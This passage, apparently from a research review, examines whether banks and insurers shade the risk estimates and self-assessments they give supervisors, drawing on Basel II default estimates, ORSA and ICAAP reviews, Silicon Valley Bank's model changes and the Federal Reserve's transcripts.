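In 2007, new international rules, Basel II, let banks use their own models to work out how much capital to hold against loans. Only the largest German banks did so, 45 of the 1,603 in the sample. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans where its own estimate of default risk determined the capital requirement and others where the requirement was fixed. Banks reported estimates for both kinds of loan to the same supervisor. Only the consequences differed, which makes this a good test of whether banks shade what they tell a supervisor.

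From 2008 to 2012, the average reported chance of default was 1.8% for loans where the estimate affected capital and 2.6% for the others. But borrowers in the first group defaulted more often. The banks' estimates for that group were below the actual default rate every year. For the other loans, the estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterward.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from at least two banks. Two banks estimating the same company's chance of default in the same year should have agreed, even if only one bank's estimate affected its capital. But the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain, also reported lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalized banks. If the banks had used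 actual default rates for the unsecured part of these loans, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew they were understating risk. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans whose risk estimates affected their capital requirements and 7.9% on the others, even though they reported the first group as safer. The supervisors could not see these rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

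A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. Banks' models contain errors, and a bank will lend most to the companies its model rates too favorably, especially when a good rating also reduces its capital requirement. Its reported default estimates would then be too low on average even if nobody shaded them. The timing is consistent with this. Banks didn't cut their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system, though the supervisor would have noticed if they had. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues can't rule out the winner's curse, but they think the interest rates are evidence against it being the full explanation.

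Overly rigid supervisory rules could also explain the gap between reported risk and actual losses, though there is weak evidence against this. Banks could raise an interest rate as soon as they heard something worrying about a borrower, but they could not freely change an approved model. If this rigidity were the cause, the gap should have been smaller where banks had more freedom over their estimates. Behn and colleagues found that it was larger, although they had too little data to establish the difference firmly.

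The comparison group is also imperfect, because banks wanted supervisors to approve the models for their remaining portfolios and so had a reason to make those estimates accurate. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore reflect extra care in the comparison group rather than shading in the other. But that extra care doesn't explain why the estimates that affected capital were too low compared with actual defaults.

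### American banks lending to the same company

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses confidential reports that 15 large banks made to US supervisors between 2010 and 2013. The reports covered 14,870 syndicated loans, each made by several banks to one company. Banks that shared a loan should have had similar estimates of the borrower's chance of default, so Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for that loan.

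The bank with the lowest estimates was on average 25% below the median, and the one with the highest was 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. If a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower than another's, its estimates of default were 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a typical estimate of 0.70%. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, which could change the capital a bank needs for a typical loan by a third.

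Poor skill would explain scattered errors but not errors in the bank's favor. Plosser and Santos tested a more plausible explanation, that bolder banks both hold less capital and see less risk. They compared each bank with itself over time and found that its risk estimates still fell when its capital did. The pattern also doesn't seem to come from banks picking the loans they feel most optimistic about, because it was at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which have less freedom to pick. It was weaker for borrowers with publicly traded shares, where more public information leaves less room for judgment.

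The study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so it can't show whether banks with little capital were too optimistic or the others too cautious. Some of the banks were also in a trial period in which the estimates didn't yet affect their capital, although they had reason to develop favorable models for later. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same main conclusions.

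The evidence in these two studies about which loans banks shade most is weaker than it looks. A small cut in a very low estimate of default saves a lot of capital, while the same cut in a high estimate saves little. Behn and colleagues therefore expected more shading on the safest loans, and found it. In their safest group, banks reported a 0.06% chance of default and 0.53% of borrowers defaulted. Plosser and Santos reasoned instead that banks would have to shade risky loans by more to save the same amount, and they found a stronger effect on risky loans. If either pattern can count as a sign of strategy, neither is much evidence for it. The comparisons of different banks' estimates for the same borrower are more convincing.

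### Trading losses in public reports

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) is a study of risk figures that banks made public. Banks report a "value at risk" for their trading desks, which in this study is the daily loss they should exceed on only one day in 100. This figure affects how much capital they must hold. The sample has 497 quarterly observations, covering 2002 to 2013, from the filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe.

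A bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure, but its losses should not exceed that figure more often. In a quarter of about 63 trading days, every bank's losses should exceed its figure about 0.63 times. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Their comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank at once. On some simplifying assumptions, this means the bank was understating its trading risk by roughly 20%.

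The main rival explanation is the financial crisis. Banks' daily losses exceeded their reported figures on an average of 0.09 days a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 days in 2007–2009. Some banks may have had bad models, which failed in the same months that losses were eating into their equity. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues used a rule under which five or more such days in a year bring extra scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge. A bank already heading past that threshold has less to lose from another bad day. Banks with four to eight such days in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 more in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. But the first group has only 24 observations, and a bank whose model has failed repeatedly may well have a bad model, so the link with equity across the whole sample is better evidence.

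These banks were writing for both their supervisor and the public. Begley and colleagues note that a bank may also understate its risk to stop customers and lenders from withdrawing their money, so the results don't show how much of the shading was meant for the supervisor. They do suggest that publication doesn't prevent shading, even when anyone can count the days on which a bank lost more than it said it would.

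### Shading, or permitted judgment?

Abbassi and Schmidt later found a similar pattern in supervisory data but interpreted it more mildly. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting* (2018) finds that banks report less risk on their loans when they face more risk in their trading, and links this to how close a bank is to its minimum capital. They think the banks were using flexibility that the rules allow and were not manipulating anything. Behn and colleagues similarly say their paper is not about outright fraud.

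A legal estimate can still lack candor. A bank may break no rule by leaving a loan officer's doubts about a borrower's management out of its estimate, but its supervisor then knows less than its own staff do. By this standard, the German interest rates are the most telling evidence in the three studies, because they give some idea of what the lenders believed. Plosser and Santos found something similar in the United States, where the estimates of banks with little capital explained less of what they charged for loans.

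None of these studies compares confidential with public reports on the same risk, so they can't show whether secrecy made the estimates somewhat more honest. But they show fairly clearly that secrecy didn't make the estimates accurate when an accurate estimate would have required the bank to hold more capital.

They also concern numbers, while an ORSA or an ICAAP contains a good deal of prose. A sentence about a weak model rarely changes a firm's capital requirement by formula, so the firm gains less by leaving it out. The firm is also less likely to be caught leaving it out. A supervisor can compare an estimate with later defaults, or with another bank's estimate for the same borrower, but it has no such benchmark for a paragraph about how well a firm manages its risks.

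## How candid are insurers' confidential self-assessments?

The best evidence about ORSA reports comes from supervisors, who sometimes publish general descriptions of what insurers submit. These descriptions probably dwell on faults, because supervisors publish them mainly to tell insurers what to fix. They cover how complete and specific the reports are much more than whether insurers left out things their staff knew.

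### Reports about another company

In January 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's insurance supervisor, sent insurers a circular about lapses in their ORSA reports. According to a summary of the circular, *ID 01/26 MAS Notice 126* (2026), several insurers had lapses, and MAS reminded the industry that an insurer can't rely entirely on its wider group's report. According to a story listed on Regulation Asia's *Monetary Authority of Singapore* page, MAS also found that stress tests were missing and requirements had been misread, and it warned against box-ticking.

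A group report can be accurate but useless for judging a subsidiary. Suppose a group has $40 billion of capital and its Singapore subsidiary has $200 million. A flood that cost the subsidiary $100 million would take half its capital but only 0.25% of the group's, so the group could reasonably leave that risk out of its report.

Insurers that submit text generic enough to fit every subsidiary, or omit a stress test their supervisor expects, are more likely to be saving effort than hiding something. An insurer with something to hide would probably include the expected test, because omitting it would invite questions. Keeping the assessments confidential doesn't make insurers put more effort into them.

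Singapore has required ORSAs since 2014, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) had similar complaints three years later. *Singapore insurers called to "refine" risk assessment reports* (Taruc, 2017) describes a review in which MAS found that insurers had "generally" met the requirements. But some used only the stress scenarios MAS had prescribed, without explaining why these suited them, and insurers paid less attention to operational and other non-financial risks. Board minutes often left it unclear whether directors had actively discussed the report. The discussions they did record were mostly about capital, stress test results and compliance, and seldom about whether the scenarios were plausible.

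(Re)in Asia's *MAS eyes AIR guidance, further RBC 2 changes by year-end* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a division head at MAS was still telling insurers not to run stress tests just to submit an ORSA. But the criticisms from 2017 and 2026 both concern "some" or "several" insurers, so we can't tell from them whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

### Similar exposures, different answers

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, has looked closely at one topic, climate change. In 2021 it asked insurers to decide whether this was a material risk for them and, if so, to test themselves against at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming well above it.

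EIOPA's 2024 check of what insurers had done covered about 85% of the market but only about 26% of the companies, so the results are weak evidence about small insurers. EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) reports that conclusions about whether the risk was material sometimes differed between countries with comparable exposures. EIOPA doubts that differences in insurers' risks fully explain this and suggests that insurers may be using different thresholds, methods or "levels of ambition".

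Plosser and Santos made a similar but much tighter comparison, using several banks' estimates for the same borrower. EIOPA compared countries, whose exposures were only roughly alike and whose supervisors were at different stages in examining climate risk. It also thinks poor data probably contributed. Insurers often told it that they lacked reliable, detailed figures on their exposures, and some used simplified methods instead.

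Some insurers may also set a high threshold for materiality because an insurer that judges climate risk immaterial does not have to do the scenario work. EIOPA's findings are consistent with this but are not strong evidence for it. It would help to know whether, among insurers with similar exposures, those with the smallest risk departments were the most likely to call the risk immaterial.

### Answers that agree too well

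The Isle of Man's financial supervisor, IOMFSA, published unusually detailed figures in its *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024). It sent a questionnaire to non-life insurers that it classes as low-impact and mostly reviews as a group rather than inspecting one by one. It received 93 responses, then asked ten of the insurers for more information and reviewed their papers. The table shows some of the questionnaire answers.

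| What the insurers said | Share |
|---|---|
| The board steered the assessment and challenged the results | 100% |
| They would meet their capital requirements if business went as planned | 100% |
| The report links their risks to their overall capital needs | 99% |
| The report includes forward-looking stress tests | 98% |
| They aim to hold more than the required capital | 88% |
| The report assesses whether their risk management is adequate | 72% |
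| The report includes a reverse stress test | 71% |
| They considered capital needs beyond the regulatory requirement | 52% |

Some of the insurers also had to check whether their risks matched the assumptions behind the standard formula, the common calculation that sets an insurer's capital requirement. An insurer whose risks differ from those assumptions may need more capital than the formula gives. Every insurer that made this check said its risks did not differ materially from the assumptions. This is surprising, because small insurers often cover only a few kinds of risk, and a general formula may fit them badly.

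The fewer insurers made the check, the less surprising it is that none reported a material departure from the formula. IOMFSA doesn't give the number, but it reports that only 15 of the 93 insurers used an actuary, and that 70% of those subject to the check did, so probably about 20 at most were subject to it. If each of 20 insurers had a 10% chance of departing materially from the formula, all 20 would truthfully report no departure about 12% of the time. If the chance were 20%, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

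That calculation also assumes the insurers are independent, which they may not be. Outside firms called insurance managers run many small insurers for their owners. The supervisor spread its ten desk reviews across all the managers, so there may be only about ten of them. If so, a few of them may have prepared most of the 93 sets of answers, and a single manager's template could explain much of the agreement.

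The supervisor noticed that a significant number of insurers had set a capital target of exactly 150%, so an insurer required to hold £10 million would aim to hold £15 million. Templates might also explain this pattern. Insurers with different risks need different cushions, so a shared round number suggests convention more than calculation. A 150% target could still be a prudent rule for a company too small to build its own model.

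Nearly half the insurers hadn't considered whether they needed more capital than regulations required, even though doing so is much of the purpose of an ORSA. Yet almost all said their reports linked their risks to their overall capital needs. Both answers could be true if an insurer assumed that it needed whatever the regulations required, but the supervisor told insurers not to assume this.

A reverse stress test starts from the insurer's failure and works backward to find what would cause it. The home insurer in the earlier example had $180 million more capital than required, and its reinsurers would pay up to $300 million for a hurricane. A reverse stress test would show that any hurricane costing more than $480 million would push it below the requirement. This test is the part of an ORSA that most directly makes an insurer write down how it could fail, and 29% of the Isle of Man insurers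 left it out.

The claim that all 93 boards challenged the results is the hardest answer to take at face value. Some surely did, but "challenge" can mean anything from rejecting a forecast to asking a single question. The supervisor now recommends that reports record each challenge and its outcome. In Singapore, MAS read the minutes and often found no evidence of active discussion.

Some insurers did admit shortcomings, however. About 27 told their supervisor that they had run no reverse stress test, although the island's code lists it among the methods an ORSA must include. About 26 said that their reports did not assess whether their risk management was adequate, which the code also requires. A supervisor can check for such omissions by reading the report. Answers were most uniform on questions that would take more work to check, such as how a board behaved or whether an insurer's risks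 fitted the formula. This pattern is consistent with insurers being more honest about things their supervisor can verify, though shared templates could also produce it.

These were small companies answering a questionnaire about their reports, so the results may not apply to large insurers, which have their own actuaries and face closer supervision.

### American reports since 2016

In May 2016 Elisabetta Russo, the NAIC's adviser on risk management, spoke about ORSA reports at an industry conference. American regulators then had 200 of them and had reviewed 70. Carrier Management reported that many lacked a description of the insurer's business strategy and an analysis of its future risks, and that the filings fell short on stress testing all key risks. The requirement was still new, so inexperience probably explains some of these shortcomings.

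Nearly ten years later, the NAIC asked for comments on its ORSA manual. It received 25 responses from regulators, insurers, trade associations and its own committee staff, and printed them without names in *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026). The content usually makes clear which side a comment came from.

The regulators' complaints had become more specific, but some were still about thin reports. One respondent said that some filings lacked detail, partly because many of the insurers were new to the process. Other insurers had cut large amounts of information because the manual asks for a "high-level summary". Another respondent had seen descriptions of individual risks ranging from just "interest rate risk" to full narratives, and thought the industry either struggled with this part or didn't want to put in the effort. Many insurers did not explain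 how they check their models, and some had not sent the signed attestation.

These problems are mostly signs of haste or confusion, but two other complaints come closer to shading the truth. According to one respondent, reports often assume that an insurer will keep paying dividends however bad the stress results are. Reports also frequently assume that a parent company can keep renewing its debts. In a real crisis the insurer would probably cut its dividend, and a parent that needed the money to service its debts could be in trouble. An insurer that makes both assumptions never has to discuss that problem. Neither comment accuses insurers of doing this on purpose.

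One insurer complained that health insurers' reports run from a few pages to more than 500, with little relation to the size or complexity of the company. It blamed regulators, saying they rarely let insurers drop material once they have included it. If that's right, regulators are discouraging candor regardless of whether the reports are public. A risk officer who adds a useful table this year may have to produce it every year, and so has a reason to leave it out.

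Regulators have since tried to make reports fuller and to review them more consistently. NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026) describes a peer review planned for August 2026, in which regulators from other states would evaluate how six states review ORSAs. The NAIC also drafted changes to the manual, including a warning that a summary still needs enough detail to explain the insurer's risks, controls and capital.

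The American Council of Life Insurers objected to a proposal that insurers break down their capital by type of risk, both now and over the years of their business plan. It said that many companies don't plan their capital that way and that the breakdown would be an "artificial exercise". The July 2026 draft contained a milder request for a summary of how each type of risk contributes to the capital calculation. Insurers also have an interest in doing less work, but their objection is reasonable because a breakdown that a company makes only for its regulator can be very precise without revealing what its managers believe.

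### The advantage of looking strong

In its manual, the NAIC says that insurers whose risk management suits their risks may not need as broad or deep a review as those with less comprehensive risk management. It therefore advises each insurer to consider whether its report "demonstrates the strengths of its framework". The changes regulators proposed in June 2026 would leave this advice in place.

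A report written with this advice in mind is still meant to persuade the commissioner, even though it is confidential. An examination takes up managers' time and may uncover expensive problems, so an insurer with weak risk management benefits if the commissioner thinks it is strong, whether or not investors can read the report.

In Berlin's model of bank supervision, a supervisor whose examinations catch 60% of false claims has to spare 40% of the weak banks that confess, so that weak banks have a reason to be honest. If it examined only half of the banks that claimed to be sound and believed the rest, it would catch only 30% of false claims and have to spare 70% of the weak banks that confess. Reviewing insurers less closely because their own reports make them look strong weakens the check in the same way.

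There are still good arguments for the NAIC's approach. Examiners have limited time and should spend most of it on the insurers with the worst risk management. The manual does not guarantee any insurer a lighter review, and a commissioner can ask for the internal papers behind a report before deciding.

Frankness can also be a sign of strength. When the hypothetical home insurer admits that its hurricane model was wrong, it also shows that it compares its models with actual losses. That might impress a good examiner more than a claim of prudent underwriting would. But the person drafting the report has to guess how the examiner will react, and if an insurer wrongly expects its candor to be well received, it faces a longer examination.

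The supervisors' findings don't show how much insurers respond to this incentive. The thin American filings are some evidence against a strong response, since an insurer promoting its risk management would probably write more than "interest rate risk". The incentive probably matters most for large insurers with skilled drafters, and in the part of an insurer's report that describes how it manages risk, where there are few numbers to check.

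### Signs of improvement

The clearest praise comes from the European regulator EIOPA, which calls the change since 2021 "clear and very positive". Most insurers in its sample now include climate scenarios in their ORSAs, which was not the case in 2021, and many quantify the possible losses. A growing number link the results to specific actions management would take, and insurers increasingly use the findings in strategic decisions. Boilerplate would be of little use in those decisions, so at least some of these reports must contain real analysis.

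ORSA reports were confidential before and after this improvement, so confidentiality alone can't explain it. The supervision did change, as EIOPA told insurers in 2021 what it expected and issued guidance in 2022 on how to do it. Insurers may also have been responding to better climate models or wider concern about climate change. But the timing suggests that a confidential report can improve considerably when the supervisor asks a precise question and then checks the answers.

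The evidence of improvement is thinner in the United States, partly because the NAIC asked in its survey what needed clarifying, not what was going well. Some insurers now send regulators a second copy of the report that marks every change from the previous year, which analysts say speeds up their reviews. When the NAIC proposed mentioning the practice in its manual, two trade associations asked it not to, arguing that trivial edits would distract or confuse readers. A marked copy would also let an examiner see within minutes how much of the report the insurer had carried over from the year before.

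## How candid are banks' confidential self-assessments?

The best public evidence on banks comes from the European Central Bank (2020), which compared the ICAAP packages that 37 of the banks it supervises submitted in April 2019. The sample leaned toward larger banks but covered every euro-area country and almost every type of business.

ECB staff and colleagues from national authorities filled in a standard questionnaire on each package, and the examiners responsible for each bank checked the main results. On many topics, they recorded whether a bank had "elaborated" or only "mentioned" the subject. A bank elaborated if it had clearly tried to explain what it did. It only mentioned a topic if, for example, it used a key word or pasted in wording from the ECB's guide. The second category is therefore a rough count of boilerplate.

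### The capital adequacy statements

The most useful results concern the capital adequacy statement, the part of the package that the management body is supposed to sign. The ECB looked for eleven topics in these statements, and the table shows five.

| Topic | Elaborated | Only mentioned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main stress tests and their conclusions | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Major changes to the process | 28 | 6 | 3 |
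| Key figures, such as risk amounts and limits | 17 | 18 | 2 |
| Actions to keep capital adequate | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| Weaknesses in the bank's own process | 14 | 11 | 12 |

Twelve banks left out their weaknesses, while an average of about three left out each of the other ten topics. Only three banks elaborated on all eleven topics, and 25 omitted at least one. The statements averaged 22 pages, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

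Banks' reluctance to criticize themselves could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. The ECB had not prescribed the list of topics, and a bank may have described its weaknesses in the internal documents it sent with the statement. Some banks may also have had few weaknesses to report. When examiners rated banks' risk data and IT systems in 2019, 31% were adequate or strong, or about 11 or 12 banks out of 37. But banks could also have weaknesses in other areas. Examiners who looked closely at how banks calculated their risks that year found material deficiencies in half of the calculations. It is unlikely that a third of the banks had no weaknesses worth mentioning.

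Some banks did much better. The ECB praised statements that described the main weaknesses, analyzed how they might affect the conclusion about capital, and explained when and how the bank would fix them.

About one bank in four left its statement unsigned, and only about one in three had every member of the management body sign it. At several banks, the signatures seemed to cover only a sentence or a short paragraph. Directors may have been wary of signing claims they could not vouch for, or the banks may not have thought signatures important.

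### Errors in the banks' favor

Each bank chose its own stress scenarios. On average, a bank's worst scenario reduced its core capital ratio (mainly shareholders' money as a share of risk-weighted assets) by 3.3 percentage points. The same banks' ratios fell by an average of 4.8 points in the European Banking Authority's 2018 test, which used a standard recession scenario. Only about one bank in ten chose a scenario that reduced its ratio more than the official one did. One bank's ratio was higher under stress than at the start.

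A bank's own scenarios should be harsher than the official recession scenario, which was not tailored to any particular bank, because the bank can target its own weak points. The ECB suspected that many banks' scenarios were too mild or missed their main vulnerabilities, or that banks had estimated the resulting losses unrealistically. A bank that wanted to look safe would pick a mild scenario, but so might a finance department that ran the test once a year because it had to. The ECB says finance departments often ran it this way.

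A third of the banks reported that at least one scenario would push them below the capital buffer they had set for themselves. A bank determined to hide bad news would not have submitted that result. However, few banks planned any action in response, which suggests that many did not take their own tests very seriously.

Banks also decide what counts as "internal capital", the resources they expect to absorb losses while they stay in business. On average, they reported 16% more internal capital than core capital. At that average, a bank with €10 billion of core capital would claim €11.6 billion of internal capital, and could say it had covered €11 billion of risks.

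About half of the banks counted bonds that convert into shares or lose their value when a bank gets into trouble as internal capital, but only one in ten of those banks justified doing so. About a third included other subordinated debt, much of which can't absorb losses while a bank is still operating, and none justified this well. A third of banks added hidden reserves, while only a quarter deducted hidden losses. Large hidden reserves can justify a higher figure. But bank share prices had been falling relative to reported equity, so the ECB thought that some banks' internal capital should perhaps have been lower than their regulatory capital.

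Across the wider group of banks that the ECB supervises, banks' own estimates of their total risk averaged 27% above the basic capital requirement, excluding the most extreme cases. Most banks therefore didn't just report the lowest number they could. But these estimates include risks that the basic requirement omits, and the estimates of the sample's largest international banks averaged 11% below that requirement.

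Poor data and methods could explain many of the errors. In 2019, 30% of the data templates that banks sent to the ECB contained obvious mistakes, such as blank cells or impossible figures. A bank trying to mislead its supervisor would avoid mistakes that a simple check can catch. Random mistakes wouldn't make nine banks in ten choose a scenario milder than the official one, but shared bad methods might, because a statistical model built on data from calm years will understate rare losses at any bank that uses it. The ECB's review can't separate deliberate understatement from poor work because, unlike the studies of banks' default estimates, it didn't compare reports that differed only in what the bank stood to gain.

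The ECB also assumed that the packages accurately described what banks did, and it did not judge whether their explanations were convincing. A bank that described two small weaknesses at length and left out its worst could still count as having elaborated on its weaknesses. In that respect, 14 is probably an upper limit on the number of banks that were candid about weaknesses in their statements.

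### What has changed since

By 2019 the statements were better than in 2017, when banks first submitted them. The ECB called them "much more established" in format and content. Banks' own stress tests had also become slightly harsher since 2015, when they showed an average fall of 3.0 points in the capital ratio. The reports were confidential throughout, so secrecy doesn't explain the improvement. The ECB had published its first expectations in 2016 and a fuller guide in November 2018, five months before the 2019 packages arrived. Banks were probably learning how to assess their capital and also, as the pasted wording suggests, what the ECB wanted to read.

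Some of the same problems remained in 2025. Capital adequacy scores improved slightly in the ECB's yearly review of the banks it supervises (*Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*), but the ECB still had concerns about the quality of banks' capital planning and the reliability of their projections. Of the corrective measures it issued, 11% concerned capital adequacy, and some measures required banks to improve their ICAAP stress tests. A bank can honestly report an unreliable projection, so these findings are better evidence of the reports' quality than of their candor.

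In 2026 the ECB had 110 banks run a reverse stress test, in which each had to find a geopolitical crisis that would cut its core capital ratio by 3 percentage points. Because the ECB set the size of the loss, a bank couldn't make itself look safer by choosing a smaller one, although it could still pick a far-fetched cause. *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that most banks produced meaningful simulations but that the stress testing in their ICAAPs still needed improvement. Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL (2026), adds that the scenarios generally reflected each bank's own vulnerabilities. As with European insurers' climate scenarios, a precise question from the supervisor seems to have produced more specific answers.

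### Silicon Valley Bank

Outsiders can seldom compare a bank's internal assessments with what happened next. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served mostly technology and life science companies, is an exception. After it failed on March 10, 2023, its main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, published a review and supervisory papers that it normally keeps confidential. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review cautions that staff had the benefit of hindsight and less than seven weeks to do the work. The papers concern the bank's risk models and stress tests rather than an ICAAP, but an ICAAP depends on the same kind of work.

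The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised from investors. Deposit insurance did not cover most of this money, and the bank put much of it into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits.

The bank had long had evidence of this danger from one of its own models, which estimated how much the value of what it owned minus what it owed would change if interest rates moved. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the results had breached the bank's limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers changed the model instead of reducing the risk. The new version assumed that customers would keep their deposits at the bank for longer.

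A simplified example shows why this helped. Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds, which lose 5% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point, and $90 of deposits. Cheap deposits are worth more to a bank when rates are high, and the benefit grows the longer they stay. If the model assumes they will stay for one year, the benefit is about $0.90 and the bank loses $4.10 overall. If it assumes three years, the benefit is $2.70 and the loss is $2.30, even though the bonds and deposits are the same.

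A consultant's study and some in-house analysis supported the new assumption, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, which covers the bank and its parent company, called that support poor. Many of the deposits were recent, the customers were unusual, and customers tend to withdraw deposits sooner when rates rise. In March the bank had also begun removing its hedges against rising rates, which the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later criticized.

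Much the same happened with the bank's test of whether it could pay depositors in a crisis. Supervisors criticized the test in November 2021, and the bank introduced a new one in mid-2022, which it repeatedly failed. At the end of August, the test showed that the bank would be about $18 billion short within 30 days. In October managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash the bank needed to pass by about $13 billion. They also worked to increase how much the bank could borrow, but had not finished by the following March.

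The test also assumed that many depositors would wait more than a month before withdrawing their money. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the next day.

Managers changed their assumptions twice in about six months. Both times, the bank was failing one of its own tests and the change made it look safer, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the reviewers couldn't tell what managers intended by the October changes, and managers may have sincerely believed the deposit study. If they did, the new figures reflected poor judgment rather than a lack of candor.

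Managers weren't very open with their own board either. They didn't properly highlight the cash problems to it until November 2022. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches of the interest rate limit, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did. A simple explanation may be that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and took no account of risk. Fear of publicity is a weaker explanation for keeping information from directors.

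Supervisors knew about many of these problems. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal monitoring report for the last quarter of 2021 that recorded the breach of the interest rate limit. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but they gave only advice until they issued a formal finding in November 2022. They also knew about the October changes to the cash test and planned to evaluate them the following year. They accepted the bank's description of its 30-day shortfall as "operational", although the reviewers later concluded that the shortfall broke a federal rule.

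Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors first downgraded it in August 2022 but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. They spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they could deliver it. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisory staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticizing a bank.

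In Berlin's model, leniency can encourage banks to admit their problems. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were lenient in practice, though not as part of any bargain, and managers still made the figures look better. They may have expected tougher treatment later, since supervision was becoming stricter. But even a candid report is of little use if the supervisor doesn't act on it, and the bank's supervisors had known about the breached limit for more than a year.

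SVB voluntarily published this measure of long-term interest rate risk for ten years, then dropped it from its last annual report, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*. Supervisors already knew about the breach, so they had information about this risk that the bank did not give investors that year. Defenders of confidentiality would predict this, although we don't know why the bank dropped the measure.

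## Has changing who reads a report been shown to change its candor?

One of the best tests of how a change in readers affects candor comes from the Federal Reserve. In 1993, the officials who set US interest rates learned that the public would probably one day read what they said in their closed meetings.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee consists of seven Federal Reserve governors and the 12 presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had kept transcripts of nearly everything. Members believed that no record remained from the tapes, and most learned of the transcripts only on a conference call in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect their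 future remarks to be published on the same terms.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had told Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The OCC makes much the same argument about banks. Researchers could check Greenspan's prediction, though, because they had transcripts from before and after the change.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied whether members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became less willing to disagree. They used a record, compiled from meeting transcripts, of whether each member spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed. They didn't rely on votes because members who argued against him usually voted with him anyway. Members voiced less dissent once they knew about the transcripts.

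That is a simple before-and-after comparison, but the economy also changed, and President Clinton appointed more academic economists to the board. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to deal with both problems. They studied the 19 people who were members in October 1993, over the four years before and the four years after. They also compared members with little experience at the Fed to veterans at the same meetings. Both groups faced the same economy, but newcomers still had reputations to make, so publication should have affected them more.

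They looked separately at two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members mostly presented views they had spent weeks preparing. In the policy discussion, members responded to Greenspan's proposal and to each other, with less chance to prepare.

The table shows changes after October 1993 as a percentage of the earlier average. The last two columns show how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. "Unclear" means the change was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

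| Measure | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers' extra change, economic discussion | Newcomers' extra change, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Unclear | +30% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Statements | Unclear | −16% | Unclear | −34% |
| Questions | Unclear | −29% | Unclear | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

In the policy discussion, members asked fewer questions and made fewer but longer statements, with more figures in them. Some of the average fall in the number of statements may not be real, because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed small interjections. Editing is a weaker explanation for the gap between newcomers and veterans, since editors had no obvious reason to treat them differently.

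### Less dissent, more preparation

Greenspan was partly right. Newcomers also stuck to a narrower range of topics in the policy discussion, and their choice of topics suggested they were less likely to dissent. By this measure, a newcomer's predicted chance of going along with Greenspan rose by about three percentage points more than a veteran's, which is a small effect. Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison using Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent and found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The evidence that publicity made the discussion stiffer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it suppressed disagreement.

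In the economic discussion, publicity seems to have made newcomers work harder. They quoted more figures, covered more varied topics and sounded less like their colleagues. Charnock and colleagues fear the opposite, that publicity will stop companies from looking into their own practices. Committee members who expect outsiders to judge their expertise have a reason to prepare, but also a reason to avoid being the only one who turns out to be wrong. This may be why newcomers prepared more and argued less.

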